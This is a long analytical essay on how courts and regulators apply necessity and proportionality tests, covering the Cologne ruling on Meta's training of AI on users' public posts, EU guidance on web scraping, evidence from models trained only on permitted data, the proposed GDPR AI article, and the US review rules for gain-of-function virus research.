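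In *Koninklijke Nederlandse Lawn Tennisbond* (2024), the CJEU held that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate if it is lawful, rejecting the regulator's contrary view. As a result, companies have since had little trouble meeting the first condition, a legitimate interest, and the argument has moved to necessity and balancing.

On necessity, the judges said the association could have told its members about the sponsors beforehand and asked whether it might pass on their data. Some members would have refused, so the association would have had fewer names to sell. The judges still treated consent as a serious alternative, which fits poorly with a strict reading of "just as effectively". The same alternative is available to almost any company that already deals with the people whose data it wants, including Meta.

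### What Meta wanted to do with public posts

In March 2024, Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the EU, that it planned to train its large language model on the data of adult European users. It announced the plan publicly on 10 June 2024, with a start date of 26 June, but postponed the training after regulators and consumer groups objected. The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for an opinion on AI models and personal data. The board adopted the opinion in December 2024, and Meta then revised its plan.

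On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that training would begin on 27 May. It would use content that adults had made public on Facebook and Instagram, including posts, comments, photos and videos, as well as people's interactions with Meta's AI. Users could object. Meta would also "de-identify" the data by removing details such as names and telephone numbers, though both sides agreed that this would not make the data fully anonymous.

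The consumer organisation of North Rhine-Westphalia, the Verbraucherzentrale NRW, applied on 12 May for an urgent order to stop Meta from using the public posts. The Higher Regional Court of Cologne held a hearing on 22 May and dismissed the application the next day, in case 15 UKl 2/25.

The court readily accepted Meta's aim, which was to offer an assistant that could answer questions in chats, plan a holiday, help people write, and generate text, images and sound, all adapted to regional customs. Citing the tennis judgment, it held that a commercial interest was enough. It found the interest clear and specific, and also real and present because Meta was about to start training. It also accepted that training on users' posts would serve that interest.

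### The alternatives

The Verbraucherzentrale proposed that Meta train on anonymised data, on synthetic data (computer-generated text and images), or only on people's interactions with its AI. It also argued that Meta had to show that it needed each item of data.

The court found none of these alternatives equally suitable. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), Meta had credibly shown that it had examined options such as synthetic data. BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR* reports that the judges accepted Meta's argument that anonymised data, or AI interactions alone, would lead to an "inferior product". *Meta Platforms (ex Facebook) Aktie*, from the German financial site boerse.de, reports that the presiding judge said when announcing the decision that training undoubtedly required large amounts of data which nobody could reliably anonymise in full.

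Two further options came up only at the hearing, and what is known of them comes from *AI hot mess*, a critical account by Paulina Jo Pesch, a law professor at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg. She spoke to two people who attended, one involved on the plaintiff's side and the other an independent observer. Both said the court suggested that Meta delay the training by two or three months, or begin with data from only one of its platforms. Meta refused, and said that using one platform was impossible. The official minutes of the six-hour hearing are three pages long and do not record the discussion.

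| Alternative | Where it came up | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Plaintiff's case on necessity | Meta had examined it; not equally suitable |
| Anonymised data | Plaintiff's case on necessity | Inferior product; full anonymisation unreliable |
| Interactions with Meta's AI only | Plaintiff's case on necessity | Inferior product |
| Data collected from the open web | Legal literature | More intrusive, and less useful for regional customs |
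| Delay of two or three months | Hearing, according to Pesch's sources | Meta refused |
| One platform first | Hearing, according to Pesch's sources | Meta said it was impossible |

The delay and the single platform came up in an argument about a different law, the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that bars the largest platforms from combining personal data from different core services without consent. The judges were looking for a way to avoid that problem, not discussing milder means under the GDPR.

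Both options would also have been useful comparators under the GDPR. Training on Instagram alone would have spared people who post only on Facebook, and Meta could have measured how well the resulting model answered regional questions before seeking more data. A delay would have given users more time to object and the court more time to examine the evidence, though it would not have made the training less intrusive. Meta had already waited eleven months since its first start date. Another three might still have been harmful, but Meta would have had to explain how they differed from the first eleven.

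Using only people's interactions with AI is a weaker alternative than it looks, because these can include requests that people never meant to publish. Many users would mind the use of those requests more than the reuse of a public comment.

The plaintiff's demand that Meta justify every single item was also too strict. Removing one post from billions would not noticeably change the model, so no single post is necessary, and nobody could train on a large collection under that rule. The court said that it must not set impossible requirements, since regulators had accepted that legitimate interest can in principle justify AI training. But judging the collection only as a whole is too lenient, because it can miss that half the data would be enough. A court could instead examine the data in blocks, such as photographs, posts older than five years, or posts by schools and clubs, and ask what each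 block adds. The Commission's figures on the age of phone records make this kind of analysis possible for data retention.

### How much Meta had to prove

The judges agreed with the plaintiff that the burden of proof lay with Meta. In ordinary German proceedings, Meta would have had to convince them fully. In urgent proceedings like these, a party only has to make its case credible, which means that the evidence must favor it at least slightly. The court had eleven days between the application and its decision, and could not refer a question to the CJEU.

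The court had no doubt that Meta depended on large amounts of data to train an AI model, and it cited a recital of the EU's AI Act acknowledging that developers of large generative models need vast amounts of text, images and video. But that finding does little to answer the necessity question, because Meta could have large amounts of data without using these particular posts. The court was more cautious about the posts themselves, finding it at least more likely than not that Meta needed them to adapt its AI to regional customs.

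So Meta's case depended heavily on the word "regional". The court dismissed web scraping as less suitable because Meta specifically wanted regional data. An aim this narrow leaves hardly any alternative, as with the advertising network that specialises in tracking. Meta's interest is genuine, since people in Cologne and Palermo write and joke differently and an assistant that misses this is less useful. But "adapted to regional customs" sets no threshold for how well adapted the assistant must be. A judge could have asked how much worse an assistant trained on other German texts would be, and on which tasks.

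Pesch's strongest criticism concerns the evidence. The judgment relies on what it calls affirmations in lieu of an oath from a Meta product director who lives in California. These are formal statements that carry criminal penalties in Germany if they are false. Pesch doubts that the threat of prosecution in Germany would matter much to someone living in California, though she says nothing suggests the statements were untrue. According to her two sources, the statements did not meet the formal requirements because one had an informal electronic signature and the other was a copy, and the plaintiff's side objected to both. She accepts that the court could have used informal statements, but says it should then have explained why they were reliable.

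Pesch also objects to the influence of the Irish regulator. The night before the hearing, it published a one-page statement describing the safeguards Meta had added on its recommendation. Barczentewicz, in *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*, took this to imply that the regulator had no objection to the plan. Pesch points out that the statement cites no provision of the GDPR. Her sources recall the judges saying they would probably have to follow the regulator's assessment. The court wrote in its judgment that the regulator had not prohibited the training "so far" and wanted first to watch its consequences closely, which falls short of a finding that the training was lawful.

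Pesch thinks companies can produce much better evidence. The GDPR and national laws give researchers more freedom, so a developer could lawfully train and test a model for research alone, without releasing it. She has in mind tests of privacy risks, such as how often a model reproduces personal details from its training data, but the same approach could test necessity. Meta could train one model with its users' posts and another without them, then have people from different regions judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If they could hardly tell the difference, training without the posts would be equally effective on any reading of that term. Pesch suspects that nobody, including Meta, yet knows whether social media data substantially improves its models.

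### The case for the ruling

Freshfields' *Higher Regional Court of Cologne backs Meta's AI training* (2025), by contrast, calls the decision convincing. The briefing, which does not state whether the firm acted for Meta, argues that an AI system needs broad and representative European data to reflect Europe's languages and cultures, that the court's approach agreed with the EDPB's opinion and the Irish regulator's assessment, and that Meta's safeguards were effective. It adds that a blanket ban on personal data in training sets would make AI training in Europe virtually impossible.

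The first argument is reasonable, because a model trained mostly on American English may work badly for a Bavarian pensioner, and ordinary people's posts contain expressions that newspapers and encyclopaedias leave out. The argument about a blanket ban is weaker, because the Verbraucherzentrale had asked the court only to stop Meta from using one collection of data without consent. Meta could still have asked its users for consent, and the general question would have been left to a fuller hearing.

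Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who supervises Meta locally, told the court that he accepted necessity in principle. His only doubts about necessity concerned especially intrusive details such as number plates and credit card numbers, and the court considered that de-identification dealt with these. But the plan as a whole worried him enough that he began urgent proceedings to bar Meta from training on German users' data for at least three months, as Taylor Wessing (2025) reported from press accounts. He gave up seeking the ban on 27 May, after the ruling, for the sake of a consistent European position. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the court's decision "unbelievable", according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*.

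### Balancing, with a right to object

Once the court had accepted necessity, it had to weigh Meta's interest against the interests of the people in the data. It found the intrusion limited for several reasons. Anyone could already read the posts and find them through search engines, so training would seldom expose a secret. Meta would remove obvious identifiers. A detail that appears only once in an enormous dataset will probably not appear in the model's answers. Users also had about six weeks to object, through a form the judges found easy enough to use.

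The court conceded that a model may memorise personal details and reproduce them, and that a developer can remove data from a trained model only to a limited extent. It also conceded that someone who has never used Facebook cannot object when a friend posts a photograph of her, and that nobody can object to posts by institutions such as schools and kindergartens. Pesch adds that Meta does not reliably detect minors who give a false age. She also cites experiments in which researchers extracted training data from several language models, including versions of Meta's Llama, and argues that too little is known about this risk to justify the court's confidence.

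The judges also refused to assume that users had expected the training. Someone who posted holiday pictures in 2015 could not have foreseen it, and the fact that other AI companies routinely scraped the web did not change what people could reasonably expect. The court thought that users had to expect the training only from 26 June 2024, the start date in Meta's first announcement. For older posts, it relied on the right to object to make up for the fact that users could not have expected the training.

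Against this, the court weighed Meta's interest, which it called very significant, partly because the AI Act aims to make Europe a leader in trustworthy AI. This gave Meta some credit for a public goal, although the judges acknowledged that the assistant served mainly commercial purposes. They noted elsewhere that the AI Act leaves the GDPR's requirements in place.

### Why the two claims ended differently

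A judge could apply one standard to Meta's advertising and its AI training and still reach different results, partly because the two used different data. For advertising, Meta tracked people across outside websites and built individual profiles of them. For AI training, it put posts that people had published themselves into a dataset with no profiles, and it let users object.

But the Cologne court was also more lenient than the CJEU. In 2023 the CJEU treated users' lack of a reasonable expectation as a major reason why their interests prevailed. In the Cologne case, users had no such expectation for anything they posted before June 2024, which is most of the content on many accounts, but the court accepted a right to object as sufficient compensation.

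The courts treated consent differently too. The CJEU held that Meta could not treat advertising as a legitimate interest without users' consent, and told the tennis association that it could have asked its members. The Cologne court mentioned consent mainly when discussing health data and other sensitive information, where it said that companies often can hardly obtain it with reasonable effort. That is plausible for a developer collecting pages from strangers' websites, but less so for Meta, which was already contacting its users by e-mail and in its apps to tell them how to object. Meta could not, however, have asked the strangers who appear in its users' posts.

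Asking users for consent would have left Meta with less data. Suppose that 30 million adults in a country have public posts, and that one in twenty responds to a notice about AI. If silence counts as agreement and everyone who responds objects, Meta keeps the posts of 28.5 million people. If silence counts as refusal and everyone who responds agrees, it gets the posts of 1.5 million. The smaller group's posts might still be enough to teach a model how people in that country write, or they might leave out the old, the rural and the less educated. Meta is far better placed to answer that factual question than a consumer organisation, so the burden of proof should matter most here, but it mattered little in the urgent hearing because of the credibility standard applied there.

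### Schleswig and the proceedings still to come

A second group, the Dutch Foundation for Market Information Research (SOMI), applied to the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein on 27 June 2025 for an order to stop the training, which had already begun. On 12 August the court dismissed the application as inadmissible, reasoning that SOMI had known of the plan since 14 April and had waited too long for the matter to count as urgent. Pesch finds this reasoning unconvincing, because SOMI was challenging training already under way, whereas the Cologne case had concerned a future plan whose details kept changing. The Schleswig court did not decide whether Meta needed the data, so its ruling neither supports nor undermines the Cologne court's finding.

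The parties could not appeal the Cologne decision. The Verbraucherzentrale said at the time that it would consider bringing main proceedings, in which Meta would have to prove its case to the full standard. The GDPR generally prohibits processing sensitive data about third parties, but the Cologne judges held that for untargeted AI training the prohibition takes effect only once the person concerned asks for removal. This solution was bold, and the judges said that main proceedings might therefore require a reference to the CJEU.

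The Irish regulator had instructed Meta to report in October 2025 on whether its safeguards were effective and adequate. Pesch's sources understood from the hearing that the regulator would not open proceedings over possible violations before then. Meta started training on 27 May, the day the court published its reasons. It had told the judges that if someone later asked it to delete their data, it would leave that data out of future training runs, and the information would gradually fade from its models.

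## Training AI models on data scraped from the web

Meta wanted posts from platforms it runs, so it could at least notify its users. Most training text comes from websites the developer does not run, and much of it is about people the developer cannot contact. In web scraping, programs called crawlers follow links from page to page and copy what they find. Developers say they cannot build good models without it.

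### OpenAI's claim and the aim behind it

OpenAI made the best-known version of this claim in written evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, published in January 2024. It wrote that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials" because copyright covers almost every kind of human expression, including forum posts and scraps of code. It added that a model trained only on public-domain books and drawings from more than a century ago might be an interesting experiment but would not meet the needs of today's citizens.

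OpenAI's sentence depends heavily on the words "today's leading". Suppose ten companies train on everything they can scrape, and an eleventh uses only text it has permission to use. If more text makes a better model, the eleventh company can't lead, however good its model is. But if a law held all eleven to the same rule, one of them would still lead. The sentence is therefore close to true by definition for any company whose rivals scrape, and it doesn't show that the public would lack useful models if scraping stopped. "The needs of today's citizens" is a better aim for a court to consider, because the court can ask what those needs are and check whether a given model meets them.

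OpenAI also chose a weak comparator in century-old books. A developer could go well beyond those without scraping the whole web, by using licensed news archives (OpenAI had signed deals with the Associated Press and Axel Springer in 2023), openly licensed text, and websites that don't object to crawlers. All of these sources can include copyrighted text. Wikipedia's articles, for instance, are copyrighted, but their licence lets anyone copy them on certain conditions. A developer may well need copyrighted text, then, without needing to take any of it against the owner's wishes.

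The Lords committee replied with a balancing argument in its February 2024 report. It said that the value of language models to society did not justify violating copyright law or its principles, and that companies should not profit from other people's work without permission or payment. This argument would hold even if OpenAI were right that there is no workable alternative.

Under EU copyright law, developers may not have to prove that they need the works they copy for training. A 2019 directive lets anyone copy works for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis, if they have lawful access and the owner has not reserved that right. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) considers how this exception applies to AI training, in a case that Like Company brought against Google in Hungary over the chatbot Gemini. Szpunar thought the questions about training hypothetical, because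 nothing suggested that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, but he analysed them anyway. His view, which does not bind the court, is that training involves copying protected works, but that this neither conflicts with their normal exploitation nor unreasonably prejudices their owners.

Data protection law is stricter for developers. Scraped pages contain a lot of personal data, such as names in news reports and arguments on forums, and a developer who relies on legitimate interest has to show that using these data is necessary for that interest.

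### What regulators ask of a scraper

Under EDPB Opinion 28/2024, national regulators examining such a claim should check that the developer has assessed and documented the legitimate interest, the necessity and the balancing. Building a conversational assistant can count as a legitimate interest. To judge necessity, regulators should compare the planned volume of personal data with less intrusive alternatives that are reasonably available and would achieve the purpose "just as effectively". Using personal data is unnecessary if the developer could achieve its purpose with a model that involves none. Safeguards that make people harder to identify can help a developer pass the test even if they do not fully anonymise the data.

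The opinion is less clear about how good an alternative has to be. The main text uses the strict formula, but a footnote quotes at length Maduro's advice in *Huber*, under which an alternative only has to perform adequately.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft that the board put out for consultation on 7 July, choose the strict formula. Regulators would ask whether there is an "equally effective and less intrusive" way. The draft covers private companies that scrape other people's websites, so it would not apply to Meta's use of its own users' posts. It permits training on large volumes of data, provided that the developer assesses before it starts which personal data it needs. Among other things, the developer should:

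- define precisely what it will collect, and consider synthetic data instead of personal data;
- filter out categories that it does not need, such as bank transactions or locations;
- exclude sites such as social networks used mainly by minors;
- exclude sites that clearly refuse scraping, for example through robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers may visit;
- remove details with a recognisable format, such as telephone numbers, and where feasible replace, anonymise or pseudonymise what remains.

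Pseudonymising data means replacing direct identifiers, such as names, with substitutes. The board says narrower collection "may be crucial" to passing the necessity test.

Narrow criteria are easy to write for a narrow product. A developer building a tool that helps Danes with tax forms can collect only Danish public-sector websites. For a general-purpose model, the draft recommends only that the developer state the objective, in particular whether it is commercial, public or scientific, and whether it is internal or external to the organisation. A description such as "a commercial general-purpose model" is too broad to show which pages are unnecessary. In the Cologne case, the difficulty was that the aim was too narrow.

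The board also thinks consent is unlikely to work, since a scraper has no direct relationship with most of the people concerned. That is realistic, but it removes the alternative that mattered most in the tennis association's case. The remaining alternatives all concern the data, and a regulator needs technical evidence to judge them.

The draft gives two examples at the balancing step. A company that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator, without any protection against misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest. A company building a text model generally can if it uses only freely accessible pages that people have manifestly made public, respects copyright owners' objections, limits memorisation, restricts problematic output, helps people exercise their rights, and names its sources. The outcome in both examples depends on safeguards, and neither example sets a limit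 on how much text a developer may collect.

### Checking products before launch

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes how it supervised AI products from 2021 to 2025. Companies consulted the regulator voluntarily, usually before they had begun to process the data, and it made recommendations on the design. The number of these cases rose significantly, partly because of generative AI. They covered subjects including the legal basis for processing, the right to object and data minimisation. The regulator also set out what good documentation looks like and where companies commonly fall short.

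Early contact helps because a developer can easily drop a source before training but can hardly remove it afterwards. But this supervision is separate from a formal inquiry, and no opponent takes part to propose alternatives. In the swimming pool example, the manager would be showing an inspector the plans for the camera while the swimmer waited outside. The inspector may improve the plans considerably, but someone still has to raise the alternatives, which are the locks and the attendant.

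### Diligence and actual harm

The EDPB acknowledges in the draft guidelines that, with current technology, nobody can easily delete personal data from a trained model. Privacy World, a blog from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, argues that the board does not fully account for this at the balancing step, where safeguards count in a developer's favour because they reduce the harm to people's rights. An output filter, for example, stops a model from displaying someone's address, but the address may remain in the model's weights, the numbers set by training. The blog concludes that the board would in effect reward "a defensible record of diligence" instead of a demonstrable reduction in the interference with those rights.

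The same critics object to the draft's comparison with search engines, which draws on a 2019 CJEU judgment that gave search engines some flexibility over sensitive data, such as health details. The critics argue that a search engine can remove a result for the person who complains, and anyone can check that it is gone, whereas a developer can only filter what the model produces.

The criticism is persuasive about output filters, but less so about measures taken before training. If a developer skips a support forum for people with depression, the posts never reach the model, and the people who wrote them are better off however the developer documents the decision. Regulators could therefore give a lot of credit for excluding sources and much less for filtering the finished product. *Privacy World* replies, in effect, that a developer crawling without fixed criteria cannot know in advance what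 it will find. That is a reason to crawl known categories of site, as the board recommends.

The necessity test also has to come before training, since developers can't easily undo training. A court that rejects a training run two years later may have to choose between leaving the model in use and ordering the developer to train another one, whereas a court that rejects a data retention law can have the stored records deleted.

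### Models trained with permission

Several research teams have tried to train models without some of the data that developers call indispensable. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester, Raffel and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest such attempt in English using openly licensed text. The team collected eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books, encyclopaedias and computer code. All of it is in the public domain or under licences that let anyone reuse and adapt it. The team used it to train two models called Comma, each with seven billion parameters (weights). The longer of the two training runs used two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

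Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, is a good comparator for Comma because one version has the same number of parameters and Meta trained it on the same number of tokens, without limiting the data to openly licensed text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%, Comma scored 49.8% and Llama 2 scored 45.8%. Comma was also better at programming, but it did worse on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, with 64.4% against 76.2%. This pattern may arise because openly licensed collections contain many papers and a lot of code but few hobby blogs and little household advice. At this size, training only on openly licensed text did little harm to average performance but changed what the model was good at.

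The gap to the best small models of mid-2025 was much larger. Alibaba's Qwen3, with eight billion parameters, scored 77% on MMLU. But Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, 18 times as many, so the gap reflects the amount of training data as well as the licences.

OpenAI's best argument is volume. At roughly four bytes a token, the Common Pile's eight terabytes of text contain about two trillion tokens, and considerably fewer once the team has removed duplicates and poor text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush, Barak and colleagues, 2023) found that a model learns almost as much from four passes over the same text as from one pass over four times as much new text, but that the benefit of further repetition fades. Four passes over two trillion tokens are therefore worth at most eight trillion new tokens, less than a quarter of what Alibaba used. A developer restricted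 to the Common Pile would run short of text well before it ran short of computing power. The French company Pleias has assembled *Common Corpus*, another collection of about two trillion permitted tokens in many languages, so the supply can grow, but it would have to do so several times over.

For *Apertus* (2025), a team from the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre chose a looser rule that leaves far more text. The team used public web pages but left out sites whose owners refused AI crawlers, applying refusals published by January 2025 to copies of the web made years earlier. It also removed identifiers such as e-mail addresses. This left about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages, enough to train models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained them using a method that discourages memorisation.

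The larger Apertus model averaged 67.5% on a set of general language tests. Meta's Llama 3.1 of the same size, released a year earlier, averaged 67.3%, and Alibaba's slightly larger Qwen2.5 averaged 69.8%. Apertus was further behind in mathematics and programming, and it was far behind the leading commercial models of September 2025.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | Rule | Result | Same test, other models |
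|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma (2025) | 7 billion | 2 trillion tokens | Public domain or open licence | 49.8% on MMLU | Llama 2: 45.8%; Qwen3: 77% |
| Apertus (2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion tokens | Public web, minus sites that refuse | 67.5% on general language tests | Llama 3.1: 67.3%; Qwen2.5: 69.8% |

Apertus and Llama differ in many ways besides their data, so this comparison can't isolate how much performance is lost by respecting refusals. Fan, Sabolčec, Ansaripour and colleagues (2025) measured this loss directly in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* by training models of 1.5 billion parameters with and without the sites that refused crawlers. The difference in general knowledge was close to zero, but models trained without the pages of major publishers did worse in specialised fields such as biomedical research.

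This kind of evidence was missing in Cologne. It suggests that for general knowledge, skipping sites that refuse crawlers is an alternative even on the strictest reading, which requires alternatives to be "equally effective". For biomedicine it is not, so a developer could argue that it needs those publishers' pages, and the publishers could answer that it should buy a licence. The result holds for small models and for refusals up to January 2025. More site owners have been refusing crawlers over time. Longpre, Mahari, Lee and colleagues (2024) reported in *Consent in Crisis* that within a year, restrictions had closed off at least 28% of the most actively maintained sources in one widely used training collection. If that continues, developers will give up more by respecting refusals.

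### Synthetic data and removable data

The EDPB repeatedly suggests using synthetic data. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja, Behl and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model whose training mixture was about 40% synthetic. The model scored 84.8% on MMLU, close to the 86.3% of a Llama model five times its size. But much of the synthetic text came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was itself trained on web data. Synthetic data can help protect privacy by reducing the number of real people's details in the next model, but this doesn't show that anyone could have built the first model without scraping.

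*SILO Language Models* (Min, Gururangan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested another alternative. The model was trained only on public-domain and permissively licensed text, while riskier text, such as copyrighted books and news, was kept in a separate store that the model draws on when it answers. On subjects that the licensed text covered poorly, the store closed about 90% of the performance gap with a model trained on a broader collection. If someone objects to the use of a document, the developer can remove it completely by deleting it from the store. The model had only 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and searching a large store makes answers slower. Still, a regulator who doubts that output filters protect anyone could ask a developer why it did not keep its most sensitive sources in such a store.

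### How much of "impossible" survives

These models disprove the broad claim that nobody can train a capable language model without taking text against its owner's wishes, but not OpenAI's narrower claim. Even Comma was trained on some copyrighted text, under licence, and neither Comma nor Apertus was a leading model when it appeared. Nobody has yet trained a model on permitted text with a frontier developer's budget, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown. It might shrink with more money and better licensing, or grow as models need more data.

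Developers could find out by training pairs of models at several sizes, one with the text they lack permission to use and one without it, and publishing how the gap in performance changes with size. Meta could have run the same kind of paired test on its users' posts. If the gap stayed the same from one billion parameters to thirty billion, outsiders would have some reason to expect it to stay the same in larger models. Developers already compare training mixtures this way to choose the best one, and some do so to learn what a model loses when they filter out dangerous knowledge.

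The evidence also has a large gap on data protection, because licences come from the owners of texts, not from the people described in them. A court judgment in the public domain may name a witness. Robots.txt has the same limitation, since a forum's owner may allow crawlers that its members would reject. The Comma and Apertus teams removed some identifiers, but neither tried to train without personal data. A general-purpose model could hardly be trained without any, since it could not then answer questions about presidents or novelists. Regulators have good reason to ask instead for a comparison between a model trained on everything and one trained without pages about private individuals.

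### The change that EU governments want

EU lawmakers may soon change the rules that regulators apply here. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws, included a new GDPR article confirming that developers may use legitimate interest for AI. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor called the article unnecessary, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. Member states explicitly opposed it in a draft of 15 April, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. It was still missing from the June compromise discussed in Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

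The article then returned under Ireland's presidency of the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws. By September a leaked draft included it as "Article 88bis", and ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement from Europe's teachers' unions, urged governments to reject it. The governments adopted it on 21 October as part of their common position, which the presidency announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

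According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, the text would let companies process personal data to develop or operate an AI system or model on the basis of a legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), without asking for consent. They would have to apply safeguards and respect the right to object, whatever the legal basis for the AI processing. Training data could contain sensitive data, such as health information, only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete them or, if that were technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

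The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, called the decision "digital expropriation". It argues in *AI* (2026) that the text would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful, including the use of old chats and data about people who have never been the company's customers. It also argues that the governments' safeguards add nothing because those duties already apply, and that the Commission never assessed the effect on fundamental rights. Noyb believes the main beneficiaries would be the large American companies that have been collecting data for decades.

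Supporters mainly want certainty, because developers already rely on legitimate interest without being sure that a court will agree. The International Center for Law & Economics told the Commission that confirming this legal basis, subject to safeguards, would make the law more workable. In IVSZ's *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), trade associations appealed to competitiveness and complained that the September draft did not go far enough. Ireland's minister Helen McEntee said that the agreed position would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). People who apply the rules are less enthusiastic. Kitson's *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (2026) reported that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals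 surveyed in Irish finance opposed letting organisations use personal data for AI without consent.

"Automatically lawful" is too strong if the text keeps its reference to Article 6(1)(f). Cornelißen points out that the balancing test would remain because it is part of that provision, and the same is true of the necessity test. A regulator could still ask why a developer did not skip sites that refuse crawlers, or why it wanted location data. On this reading, the article would mainly settle that developing AI can be a legitimate interest, which the EDPB has accepted since 2024.

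noyb is mostly right about safeguards. People already have a right to object when a company processes their data under legitimate interest, so the reference usually adds nothing. It would help only if the company relied on a different ground, such as a contract.

The more serious risk is how judges would read the article. The Cologne court cited a recital of the AI Act in Meta's favour, although recitals only explain a law. With an operative article in the GDPR itself, a developer could argue that lawmakers have already decided that AI training needs personal data, and a court in urgent proceedings might well agree. Lawmakers could prevent this with one sentence requiring the developer to show that less intrusive data would not be enough. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the two data protection bodies made the related request that any such article clarify how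 developers should carry out the legitimate interest assessment.

The article is not yet law. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council position, although noyb lists Germany among its supporters. According to Cornelißen, Germany's main complaint was that the package protects trade secrets too weakly. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, wrote that the European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027 and that its political groups were still far apart in October. Parliament, the Council and the Commission can begin negotiations only after Parliament has agreed its position, and until they finish, developers have to meet the current necessity test.

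## Research that makes viruses more dangerous

The necessity tests described so far mostly protect people's privacy. In 2017 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a similar test for a physical danger. Scientists who wanted federal health funding to make a potential pandemic virus spread more easily or cause worse disease had to convince reviewers that no safer method would answer their question. Biologists call this "gain-of-function" research because the virus gains an ability. The test is a closer model than data protection law for judging AI developers' claims about dangerous capabilities, because the reviewers had to decide whether anyone should create the dangerous thing at all.

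### The bird flu dispute and the funding pause

H5N1 bird flu occasionally infects people but does not spread easily between them. In 2011 two research teams, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, announced that they had made versions of the virus that could pass between ferrets through the air. Flu researchers often use ferrets as stand-ins for people because the two species have similar airways. The teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could evolve this ability in nature. Critics feared that an altered virus might escape, or that someone might use the published methods to make a weapon.

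A US advisory board first urged journals to leave out the details, then changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. Researchers working on the virus had meanwhile agreed to pause their work. They resumed in January 2013, and a month later the US government issued new rules for work on H5N1 and other dangerous pathogens, as Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

Two lapses at federal laboratories renewed the concern in 2014, although neither involved gain-of-function research. In June government scientists sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they thought they had killed. In July other government scientists found forgotten vials of smallpox in a cold room. *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, recounts both incidents. That autumn the government paused funding for research expected to make influenza, SARS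 or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, identified 21 affected projects.

HHS ended the pause in December 2017 by adopting a review procedure known as P3CO, short for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight".

### Eight conditions for a grant

HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) applied to proposals that a funding agency "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This meant a pathogen that was likely to spread uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death, and that had been made more transmissible or more virulent. The framework excluded viruses found in nature, disease surveillance, and work to develop and produce vaccines. An HHS review group judged each proposal against eight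 criteria and had to advise against funding any proposal that failed even one.

| Criterion | Closest step in the proportionality test |
|---|---|
| 1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound | Suitability |
| 2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic | Legitimate aim |
| 3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks | Balancing |
| 4. No feasible, equally efficacious method would answer the same question with less risk | Necessity |
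| 5. The researchers and their institution can work safely and respond to accidents | None (a safeguard) |
| 6. The researchers will communicate their results responsibly | None (a safeguard) |
| 7. The type of funding allows continuing oversight | None (a safeguard) |
| 8. The research is ethically justifiable | Balancing, in part |

The HHS review was a matter of funding policy, not rights law. Scientists have no right to a federal grant, so HHS did not have to justify a refusal the way a government must justify interfering with a right. Applicants who could not persuade the reviewers did not get the money. The people an escaped virus would endanger had no part in the review.

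Criterion 4 uses the strict "equally effective" reading of necessity, which Maduro rejected in *Huber*. Suppose a proposed experiment would identify ten mutations for flu monitors to watch for, and safer experiments would identify eight. The proposal passes criterion 4 even if the safer experiments carry a thousandth of the risk. As with the changing-room camera, only the difference between the experiments should then count in the balancing. But criterion 3 refers to "overall" risks and benefits, so a reviewer could easily credit the dangerous experiment with all ten mutations.

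The words "the same question" matter as much, because the applicant writes the question and can word it to favour the method it already prefers. If a laboratory asks which changes would let a bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals, it has almost no way to find out except by making such a virus. If it asks how health agencies could detect a bird flu pandemic sooner, it has many options, including testing more poultry workers. Meta similarly favoured its preferred method by defining its aim as an assistant adapted to regional customs.

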